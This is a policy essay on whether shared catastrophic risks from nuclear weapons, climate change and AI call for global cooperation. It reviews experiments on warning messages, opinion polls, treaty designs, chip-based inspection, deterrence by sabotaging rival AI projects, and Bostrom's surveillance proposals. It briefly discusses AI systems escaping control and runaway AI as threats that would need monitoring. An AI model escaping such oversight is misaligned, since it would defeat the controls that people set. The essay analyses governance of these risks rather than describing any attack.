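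Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that he is describing a rivalry that already exists. China was investing heavily in AI before he wrote, and gentler American language would not have stopped it. This reasonably answers the claim that the essay causes the race, but not the objection about a Chinese attack. He also dismisses a pause very quickly, even though he thinks reaching superintelligence may take an enormous government effort. If it does, governments could slow it down considerably by not paying for it.

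An agreement might be easier to reach than in 1946 because nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give it up while the other waited. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that outsiders can check nuclear activities more easily than AI development, and that private companies now do most AI development. A nuclear power also gains little from more bombs once it can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

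### Existential security

In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed that policy be guided by existential security instead of national security. Existential security would protect humankind from dangers of its own making that could destroy civilisation or cause extinction. National security protects the state, usually against other states and by military means, and "human security", a term common at the United Nations, concerns the safety of individuals. Sears thought that treating existential dangers as matters of national security could make them worse.

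Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, applies the idea to nuclear weapons and concludes that it probably requires abolishing them. He cites a war game about Taiwan in which three of 15 runs ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. This supports his point that a country can lose everything through the policy meant to protect it, though the proportion is not a forecast because the players had no real cities to lose.

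If that is so, it is puzzling that nuclear powers keep their weapons. Lewis-Jones explains this by "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Countries that have long seen themselves as nuclear powers would lose part of that identity by disarming, even if disarmament made them safer. He wants the great powers to return to the Palme Commission's idea of common security.

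Identity may be part of why governments keep nuclear weapons, but fear is often enough to explain it. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Even a government that does not see nuclear weapons as part of its identity could conclude from this that giving them up is dangerous.

Lewis-Jones accepts that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national interest. This makes the idea more practical but less distinctive, because far-sighted national security would be enough wherever a nation's interests coincide with humanity's. An appeal to national interest is least likely to work where the two diverge, as when a policy protects a country now but puts most of the risk on foreigners or later generations. Nuclear deterrence may be such a policy.

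### Who speaks for humanity

A warning on behalf of humanity gives power to whoever issues it. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry that a "global security elite" would decide what threatens humanity and what everyone must give up to prevent it. Emergency powers that now belong to states would extend to the whole planet, while the existing hierarchy of countries remained in place. They also note that people have often used "humanity" and "civilisation" to exclude others, and to justify violence against those they called savages.

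Hobson and Corry are more concerned when the danger is a risk rather than a definite threat. An enemy army is a definite threat, and emergency measures against it can end when it is defeated. A risk is a condition that makes some future harm possible, and such conditions are everywhere. Bostrom argued in 2019 that if technology one day lets small groups destroy civilisation, preventing this might require surveillance of everyone on Earth. Hobson and Corry regard his argument as the most dramatic sign so far of where the reasoning leads.

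The Baruch Plan gives their worry some historical support. Baruch spoke for humanity, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, while the other powers gave up their veto over punishment. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. He had his own reasons for saying so, but the plan would have preserved it for a time.

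Similar fears arise over climate change. Martin (2022) notes in *Climate Change and Global Security* that critics link treating non-military problems as security issues to stronger executive power, secrecy and the suspension of individual rights. The paper *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025) accepts that existential security would be costly and carry such dangers.

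Sears conceded part of the objection in a message that Belfield quotes. He wrote that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference" in its effort to create a single humanity, and that setting a global priority demands a truly global discussion. His supporters can add that governments have already acquired secret services, nuclear arsenals and mass surveillance in the name of national security. A treaty of mutual restraint would mainly bind the most powerful states, so it need not give anybody new powers over ordinary people.

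That reply depends on which measures a treaty contains. Limits on the largest data centres would affect a few companies, while stopping anyone from making a pathogen might mean monitoring many laboratories and perhaps homes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to manage AI as a continuing risk, through ordinary laws like those for medicines and aircraft. Hobson and Corry's warning applies here too, because a continuing risk can justify keeping controls in place indefinitely. Courts and parliaments able to repeal the controls would reduce this danger, but no world parliament exists that could repeal international controls.

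In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the related charge that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines the beliefs that humans should explore becoming something beyond human, that more happy lives always make the world better, and that effects on the distant future usually matter most. Under the original definition of existential risk, a billion years in which people lived fairly and sustainably but without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction.

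Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which the second belief belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and to let a much wider range of people decide which risks are worth taking.

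Unrepresentative beliefs are not necessarily false, as they acknowledge. The case for preventing nuclear war also does not depend on any of the three. Someone who cares only about people alive today has reason enough to prevent a war that could starve 5 billion of them. The charge is stronger where the answer depends on how much the distant future counts, as when people weigh a delay to AI against the lives AI might save. It also applies to Lewis-Jones, whose version of existential security gives no value to futures in which people survive but "advanced civilisation" does not. Many people would probably disagree, including some who have little access to advanced civilisation today.

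Wider participation would not guarantee cooperation, because voters may care more about their own country than experts do. Some campaigners therefore focus on leaders. Rufo Guerreschi, who heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, describes a campaign aimed at about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to take the lead on a treaty with China. This could be much quicker than winning over the public, but it would let very few people decide on humanity's behalf. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so the campaigners would still have to persuade more people.

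## Whether warnings of common danger change minds

Campaigners for an AI treaty usually assume that a warning can change what the public wants. A warning might make people more worried, lead them to see foreigners as part of the same "us", win their support for international agreements, or get them to act. Each of these effects can happen without the others, and researchers have studied worry much more than the rest.

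### Rivals with a common problem

The best-known evidence that a shared problem unites rivals comes from a summer camp. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, most aged eleven, to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They split the boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and had them compete for prizes. The groups soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins, and eating together did not reduce the hostility. Then the staff cut off the camp's water and blamed vandals, and later pretended that the truck fetching food would not start, so the groups had to work together. Before these tasks, about 7 per cent of the friends each group named belonged to the other group. Afterwards the figure was 36 per cent for the Rattlers and 23 per cent for the Eagles.

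Even after learning about the water, the boys were quarrelling again by supper. Their hostility faded only after several joint tasks, each of which they could finish within hours. So the study supports the idea that working together reduces hostility, but it provides little evidence about whether a warning can start cooperation.

Sherif's Robbers Cave experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It had no comparison group, so the boys might have tired of fighting anyway. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry used Sherif's archive to show that he had abandoned a similar camp in 1953, where the boys refused to turn on one another and grew suspicious of the adults. If the staff at Robbers Cave created much of the rivalry, it may have been unusually easy to end.

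Pyszczynski, Motyl and colleagues (2012) tested a warning more directly in *Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War*. They found that thinking about climate change as a shared global threat could, "at least under some circumstances", make people less willing to support war and more willing to support international cooperation. Pacific Standard's *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War* called the evidence tentative. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. That matters because Tom Pyszczynski helped develop terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their own group, and 21 laboratories later tried and failed to reproduce one of the theory's standard findings.

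In the same year, Immo Fritsche and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. Germans and Britons who read about how climate change might harm their own country expressed more authoritarian views and judged groups such as criminals more harshly. Both results could be right if people respond differently to global dangers than to national ones. A large experiment that gave both messages to similar people could test this.

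### Whether one danger crowds out another

Some critics think warnings about human extinction do harm even if they change minds. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender have argued that such talk draws attention away from the damage AI already does, for instance through biased decisions.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines about a threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader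 in four moving up a point.

Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. This drop is the best evidence for the objection in the three experiments, but the third and largest experiment didn't find one. Participants in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

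The results count against the idea that readers stop caring about bias once they hear about extinction, but they are less informative about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings about the future could still affect research funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. For example, a ministry with ten AI specialists can move five of them from working on discrimination to working on loss of control, even if voters care about discrimination as much as before.

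According to the psychologist Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people who become more worried about one threat worry less about others. If that were true, every successful warning about AI would make climate policy a little harder to pass. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test because it suddenly gave people something new to worry about.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, their view of how serious climate change was did not change significantly, and on the fourth it fell by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Even during lockdown, 55 per cent considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33 per cent for COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word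 "climate" fell by more than half. Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China, where people paid less attention to climate change as they became more concerned about the pandemic, but did not become less worried about climate change.

In autumn 2023, a survey asked 2,014 Ukrainians how much the war had changed their lives and how worried they were about extreme weather in the next three years. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, report that the people whose lives had changed completely were the most worried about extreme weather. About 56 per cent of them were highly worried, compared with 44 per cent of those the war had affected least. The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war increased the worry. Anxious people may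 give high answers to both questions.

Other studies found different results. During the pandemic, climate concern fell slightly in Norway and rose in several other European countries. On balance, worrying about one danger does not seem to make people worry less about another, but attention is more limited. That is a problem for anyone who wants treaties on several dangers, since each treaty takes officials years to negotiate.

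### A race to win or a danger to share

Governments present AI both as a contest between nations and as a common danger, but few experiments compare the two. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes one of the earliest, a 2018 survey of Americans about an arms race with China. Some participants read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, some read that a race could lead to a catastrophic war, and some read a similar warning with an appeal to common humanity. Most of the messages did little, but the plain warning about war lowered support for spending more on military AI. The danger therefore persuaded people more than the appeal to humanity did, though the experiment is now eight years old and most Americans had thought little about AI at the time.

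More recent tests are small or concern other subjects. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot in which 42 participants imagined having to decide whether to attack China to stop a runaway AI system. The sample was small and did not represent the public, so the pilot can do little more than suggest a hypothesis. *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* reports a much better experiment in six European countries. People judged the same climate policy proposals after an introduction about either limiting climate change or securing energy supplies. Average support did not differ significantly between the two introductions.

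Opinion polls are far more common, but their results depend heavily on the options they offer. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until they can show it is safe and controllable. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters about similar ideas in several ways.

| Question | In favour of holding back | Against, or for the alternative |
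|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The same poll could therefore support a headline that most voters want a ban or that most reject one. The most natural reading is that voters want strict rules and would accept a ban if it were the only option offered. The first question also mentioned no downside to agreeing.

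Many Americans still choose safety when pollsters mention a trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in February 2026 that voters generally preferred safety rules even if these slowed development. But many also want the United States to lead the world in AI. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how important this was, only 22 per cent said it mattered little or not at all.

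Much of the support for cooperation is for cooperation with allies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55 per cent favoured coordinating safety standards with allies and 26 per cent were opposed. Gallup found that Americans in both parties would rather develop AI with allies than alone. This support is not enough to establish Premise 5, because a government can work closely with its allies to beat its rivals.

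Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust most to manage very capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, ahead of the US government or private firms alone. People who thought monitoring AI was important were more likely to choose the multinational option. This fits premise 5, but it is only a correlation, and the question left open whether China would be a partner.

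The best evidence from outside the West comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Overall, people chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often when it put safety first, but only about 3 points more often when it was international.

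Respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Public support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most. Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to contradict their government's position, but their answers also fit a more hopeful view of AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites figures showing that more than 85 per cent of people in China think AI does more good than harm, compared with less than 45 per cent in the United States.

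People who saw AI as risky more strongly preferred safety over innovation. The preference for international rules was strongest among people who already favoured giving up some sovereignty to solve global problems. A warning might therefore persuade someone that AI needs strict rules, but not that those rules should be international rather than national. International rules were more popular for military AI than for AI in the workplace or the police, perhaps because people can see why one country's restraint in war depends on another's.

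### Fear and fatalism

Frightening messages can change people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found an average effect of about 0.29 standard deviations, which is modest but useful. The effect was larger when the messages also told people what to do. Most of these studies, however, were about health risks, which people can often reduce themselves, for example by quitting smoking, whereas a person who fears nuclear war cannot personally get rid of the warheads.

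Surveys suggest that this sense of helplessness matters. Many Americans think a nuclear attack could affect them, yet few name nuclear war as their country's main problem. In the 1980s, Howard Schuman and his colleagues found that some people put the danger off to the distant future, while others said they could do nothing about it. A warning that makes the danger seem larger doesn't address either belief.

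Fear can also lead people to reject the warning. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) reports two experiments in which messages about the dire consequences of global warming made some people less likely to believe in it. It suggests that such messages threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by doubting the science. The experiments were small, and the effect depended on how strongly people held that belief, so the results don't show that alarming messages usually backfire.

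A much larger study in 2024 measured belief and action separately. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short climate messages and exercises on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 per cent, more than any other approach. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, but by only 2.6 per cent. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task. None of the 11 approaches, including the negative message, made them do more of it, and several made them do less.

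Warnings of extinction from AI may be a poor way to recruit campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Threats to jobs and children had the most. Advocacy groups ran the test to improve their own campaigns, and it measured what people said after reading a message. The result is still a problem for premise 5, because a government can respond to fears about jobs and children with national laws, so the messages most likely to get people to act may make the weakest case for a treaty.

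Despair could be a further obstacle. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56 per cent agreed that "humanity is doomed". The survey did not establish whether those who agreed do less about the climate than other people, and some of them may be among the most active campaigners.

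### Naming several dangers at once

Speakers like Harari hope that presenting nuclear war, ecological collapse and AI together will strengthen the case for cooperation. No published experiment seems to have tested this by comparing a warning about all three with a warning about only one.

The statement on AI extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Neither survey gave a comparable group a version that mentioned only AI, so it is unclear whether the comparison with nuclear war made AI seem more serious or made some people think the claim exaggerated.

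The most relevant experiment suggests that a warning about one threat can be less persuasive when it mentions others too. LMU's *Climate policy* reports that in April 2022 the political scientists Philipp Genschel, Julian Limberg and Laura Seelkopf asked 21,000 people in 17 European countries about taxes on fossil fuels. Without any introduction, about 28 per cent supported such taxes. A sentence about the climate crisis raised support to around 40 per cent. When the introduction also mentioned COVID-19 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine, support fell back to roughly 30 per cent. Saying that the worst effects of climate change might be far off and uncertain lowered support much less, to 37 per cent.

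This result should caution anyone who lists dangers to persuade people, but it doesn't refute Harari's approach. The introductions presented the other crises as competing for attention, and a fuel tax does nothing about a virus, whereas Harari claims that the dangers he describes have a common remedy. To test his approach, researchers could tell some people about AI alone, some about nuclear war alone and some about both as problems that the same governments must solve together. They would then need to ask participants in all three groups, in China as well as the United States, whether they would accept a treaty that limited both their own country and its main rival.

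## What kinds of cooperation the argument supports

Two or twenty countries may be enough to prevent a danger that threatens every country. For example, a treaty limiting AI in just the United States and China could cover nearly all of the most capable systems. Premise 3 is that no country can prevent any of these dangers alone. Premise 4, that the world therefore needs global cooperation, doesn't follow if "global" means that every country must take part.

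How many countries must cooperate depends mainly on who can cause the harm. The United States and Russia own more than four-fifths of the world's nuclear warheads, and the G20 group of large economies produces about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions. Agreements among these countries could remove most of the danger even if no other country signed. But if a few people with a laboratory could make a virus that killed billions, a single country that allowed this could undo the efforts of all the others.

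Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges every state to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing grave and irreversible harm. If they are right, a government cannot excuse its inaction by pointing to its rivals. They concede that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires. Even a clear duty would do little to change each government's incentives, since no court can force the United States or China to obey.

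### Five forms of cooperation

| Form | Who must join | How cheating comes to light | What cheating costs | How the arrangement fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | nearly every state | reports and inspections | often only embarrassment | it asks too little, or nobody enforces it |
| Small club | states that control most of the trade or technology | members' own checks | lost trade or technology | outsiders retaliate or find other suppliers |
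| Technical standard | enough large markets | inspection of equipment | exclusion from those markets | people use approved equipment dangerously |
| Mutual deterrence | only the rivals | spying and satellites | retaliation or sabotage | an error, or a target that nobody can reach |
| World government | everyone | police and surveillance | punishment by force | nobody can leave or resist if it turns bad |

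The number of states that join a treaty is a poor measure of how well it works. Nearly every state belongs to the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024, originally a 2019 survey) reports that the chemical convention had an organisation with about 500 staff, a budget of around €70 million a year and teams of inspectors, while the biological convention had three staff and no inspections.

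Technical standards can succeed where promises about behaviour fail. Early treaties on oil pollution limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, where violations were hard to detect. In the 1970s governments required large new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector in any port could see. Once enough important ports required these tanks, shipowners wanted them too. AI companies could similarly adopt common standards for secure test environments. However, a tanker's ballast tanks stay in place after an inspection, while an AI company could pass one and give its model more freedom the next day.

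### What made the ozone treaty work

CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade, and they later agreed to stop using them.

The cuts were worth far more to the United States than they cost, whatever other countries did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated their cost to the country at $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer over many decades, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if the treaty's other members acted too. Chemical companies could also make money from the substitutes, so they had less reason to fight the ban.

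The harder task was to bring in countries that had less to gain, and to stop CFC factories from moving there. The treaty restricted members' trade with outsiders in CFCs and in products that contained them. To see how this works, take a country in the earlier model of 100 countries, where acting costs it 0.95 after counting its own share of the benefit. Suppose that losing all trade in the affected goods would cost it another 3, and that a share m of the other countries have joined. If it stays out, it loses its trade with members, worth 3m. If it joins, it pays 0.95 and loses its trade with outsiders, worth 3(1 − m). Joining is better when

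3m > 0.95 + 3(1 − m)

which means that m must exceed about 0.66. Below that share every country prefers to stay out, and above it every country prefers to join, so the trade restrictions have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The negotiators dealt with the danger of a slow start by delaying the treaty until at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. The match with 0.66 is a coincidence, since a different trade loss would give a different share.

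Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the Montreal Protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. They have also caught cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again.

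| Condition | CFCs | Carbon | Warheads | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitutes exist | yes | for electricity and cars, less so for cement and flying | no | no, though more of the older chips can help |
| Outsiders lose valuable trade | yes | only where large importers charge for carbon | very little | yes, until they can make their own |
| Joining ends the penalty | yes | yes | only for civil nuclear technology | not under current American policy |
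| Outsiders can detect cheating | yes, in the air | mostly, from fuel use and satellites | launchers yes, stored warheads hardly | large data centres yes, what runs in them hardly |

Carbon comes closest to meeting these conditions, but almost every export takes some fossil fuel to make, whereas restrictions on CFCs affected a narrow range of goods. Warheads fit worst, because nobody trades in them and the Non-Proliferation Treaty can offer only help with civil nuclear power. Suppliers generally refuse to sell reactors and fuel to countries outside the treaty, but this did not stop India from building a bomb, and in 2008 they exempted India from this restriction.

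### Clubs for carbon and chips

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from countries outside. The tariff would penalise countries for not joining, so it would not vary with the carbon emitted in making the goods. In Nordhaus's simulation of 15 regions, cooperation largely collapsed without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a tariff of 10 per cent attracted far fewer. As with Barrett's voluntary treaties, wide membership was easiest to achieve when the commitments were small.

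Nordhaus wanted to change trade law so that outsiders could not retaliate, but that change would itself need wide agreement. The European Union has chosen a milder measure, and since January 2026 has charged importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the emissions from making them. An exporting country can collect that money itself by taxing the same emissions. This is a real incentive, but it affects only a small part of the country's economy. Russia has already challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization.

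A club might have more power over AI, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe has proposed "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. As under the Montreal Protocol, an excluded country could get the restricted goods by accepting the rules.

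China cannot end American limits on its access to chips by joining an agreement, because the United States uses them to stay ahead. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese customers' use of chips in foreign data centres. These limits also encourage China to make its own chips, which would weaken any future club. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China has ordered few H200s while it builds up its own production, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

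### What inspectors can borrow from nuclear control

Many plans for an AI agreement rely on inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect, AI changes faster than institutions do, and governments disagree about the danger.

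The most useful method AI inspectors could borrow from nuclear inspectors is tracking a scarce physical input. They could count chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium and enriched uranium. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 a second in practice. A data centre with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days, whereas a country that hid 1,000 chips from the inspectors would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore overlook a fair number of chips and still detect a dangerous project.

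But this protection wears off as methods improve. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years the hidden chips could do the same job in about three and a half months. A bomb, by contrast, still needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, however good its design. Hatz also notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear material has no equivalent to a trained model released for anyone to copy.

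Inspectors would also struggle to tell permitted AI from forbidden AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American inspectors dealt with a similar problem under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement can show that an AI model is safe. Researchers can partly trace how a model produces its answers, but not well enough to satisfy all experts, let alone a suspicious government.

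Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. Baker thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. That seems plausible for a limit on very large training runs, but much less plausible for a ban on particular uses of AI.

Detecting violations also achieves little by itself. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Hatz's review also includes the argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If so, inspectors can help governments keep an agreement they already want, but cannot give them a reason to want one.

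Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is useful even where nuclear institutions don't transfer, because it provides concepts, warnings about failure and examples of bold proposals that leaders once took seriously. This is fair, but it makes the comparison hard to refute, since both similarities and differences count as lessons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that cannot agree on inspections might still restrain one another through fear, as in the "mutual assured AI malfunction" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed. The rivals of a country close to superintelligence might begin by spying on it and secretly degrading its training runs, then attack its power supply or networks, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this deterrence already largely exists, and they want governments to make it more stable by clarifying what would trigger an attack and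 building data centres away from cities.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while this version requires someone to attack first, before the rival's project succeeds. Suppose a government thinks the project will succeed with probability p, which would cost it 100. Sabotage would stop the project 60 per cent of the time, but has a 20 per cent chance of starting a war that also costs 100. The government gains by attacking if

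0.6 × 100p > 0.2 × 100

so it attacks only if p is above one-third. A country can therefore keep building for as long as its rivals think success is unlikely, and may finish before they change their minds. They may also attack a harmless project because they overestimate p. Warning systems can detect a missile launch within minutes, but the only sign that a model is close to superintelligence might be an internal test result.

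The proposal also conflicts with another in Hatz's review. Seth Baum and colleagues suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Those threats are meant to deter attacks on data centres, but the proposal from Hendrycks and his co-authors needs data centres to be open to attack. If governments adopted both ideas, each side might expect to get away with sabotaging the other while expecting its own threats to prevent sabotage in return.

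Fear of sabotage might allow time for talks. But like nuclear deterrence, it would leave a risk that adds up for as long as the standoff lasts, and it would not stop a small group from misusing a model already available to everyone.

### World government and the vulnerable world

At the other extreme, some dangers might require control over every state and even every person. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Laws and threats would not have saved cities, because a few people would have used the method whatever the penalty.

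Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting or solve problems with one another, and people have very varied motives, including some who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

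His remedies depend on the kind of danger. If individuals can easily cause mass destruction, states need to watch everyone closely enough to intervene in time. If states gain by striking first, they need a world authority that can stop them, and domestic surveillance might make matters worse. If millions of people each do a little harm, as with carbon emissions, governments can identify most polluters afterwards without constant monitoring. Misuse by individuals is therefore the only danger in the shared-threats argument that could justify surveillance of everybody. To prevent an AI system from escaping control, inspectors would need to watch developers and data centres, and perhaps many more people once powerful models could run on ordinary computers.

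Bostrom describes what full surveillance might involve. Everybody would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would decide whether to intervene. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income.

Besides the financial cost, errors in identifying potential attackers could do serious harm. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,200 people worldwide, would destroy a city if it were easy. A system that recognised 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would miss about eight attackers and flag 8.2 million innocent people, about a thousand for each real attacker. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

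The most serious objection is that such a system could itself bring tyranny. Bostrom concedes that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow people to try anything better. He leaves it to others to weigh these dangers. His definition of devastation makes that harder, because it includes some disasters that could be less bad than the tyranny. The death of 15 per cent of humanity would count as devastation, but the survivors could recover, whereas a world tyranny that nobody could overthrow would be an existential catastrophe.

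Ćirković adds in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppression may create more people who want to destroy civilisation. The effect takes its name from a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence about real people, and the effect would have to be very large to outweigh good surveillance. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of attacks, the number of would-be attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit, but if it stopped only half, the number would only have to double.

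Ćirković would rather reduce totalitarianism and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can identify the dangerous ones. He compares this to the way a good mechanic understands a car, but unlike a car, the technologies of the next century have not been designed. A map of the most dangerous ones would also help attackers.

Harari's "global rules" require nothing like universal surveillance, and targeted controls can reduce some of the danger without it. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, so that laboratories would not need their own machines to make it.

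### Whether to handle the dangers together

Rhodes and Kemp found that no central body had the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response to them. Each danger has its own treaties, with different members and gaps. This fragmentation matters more because the dangers affect one another.

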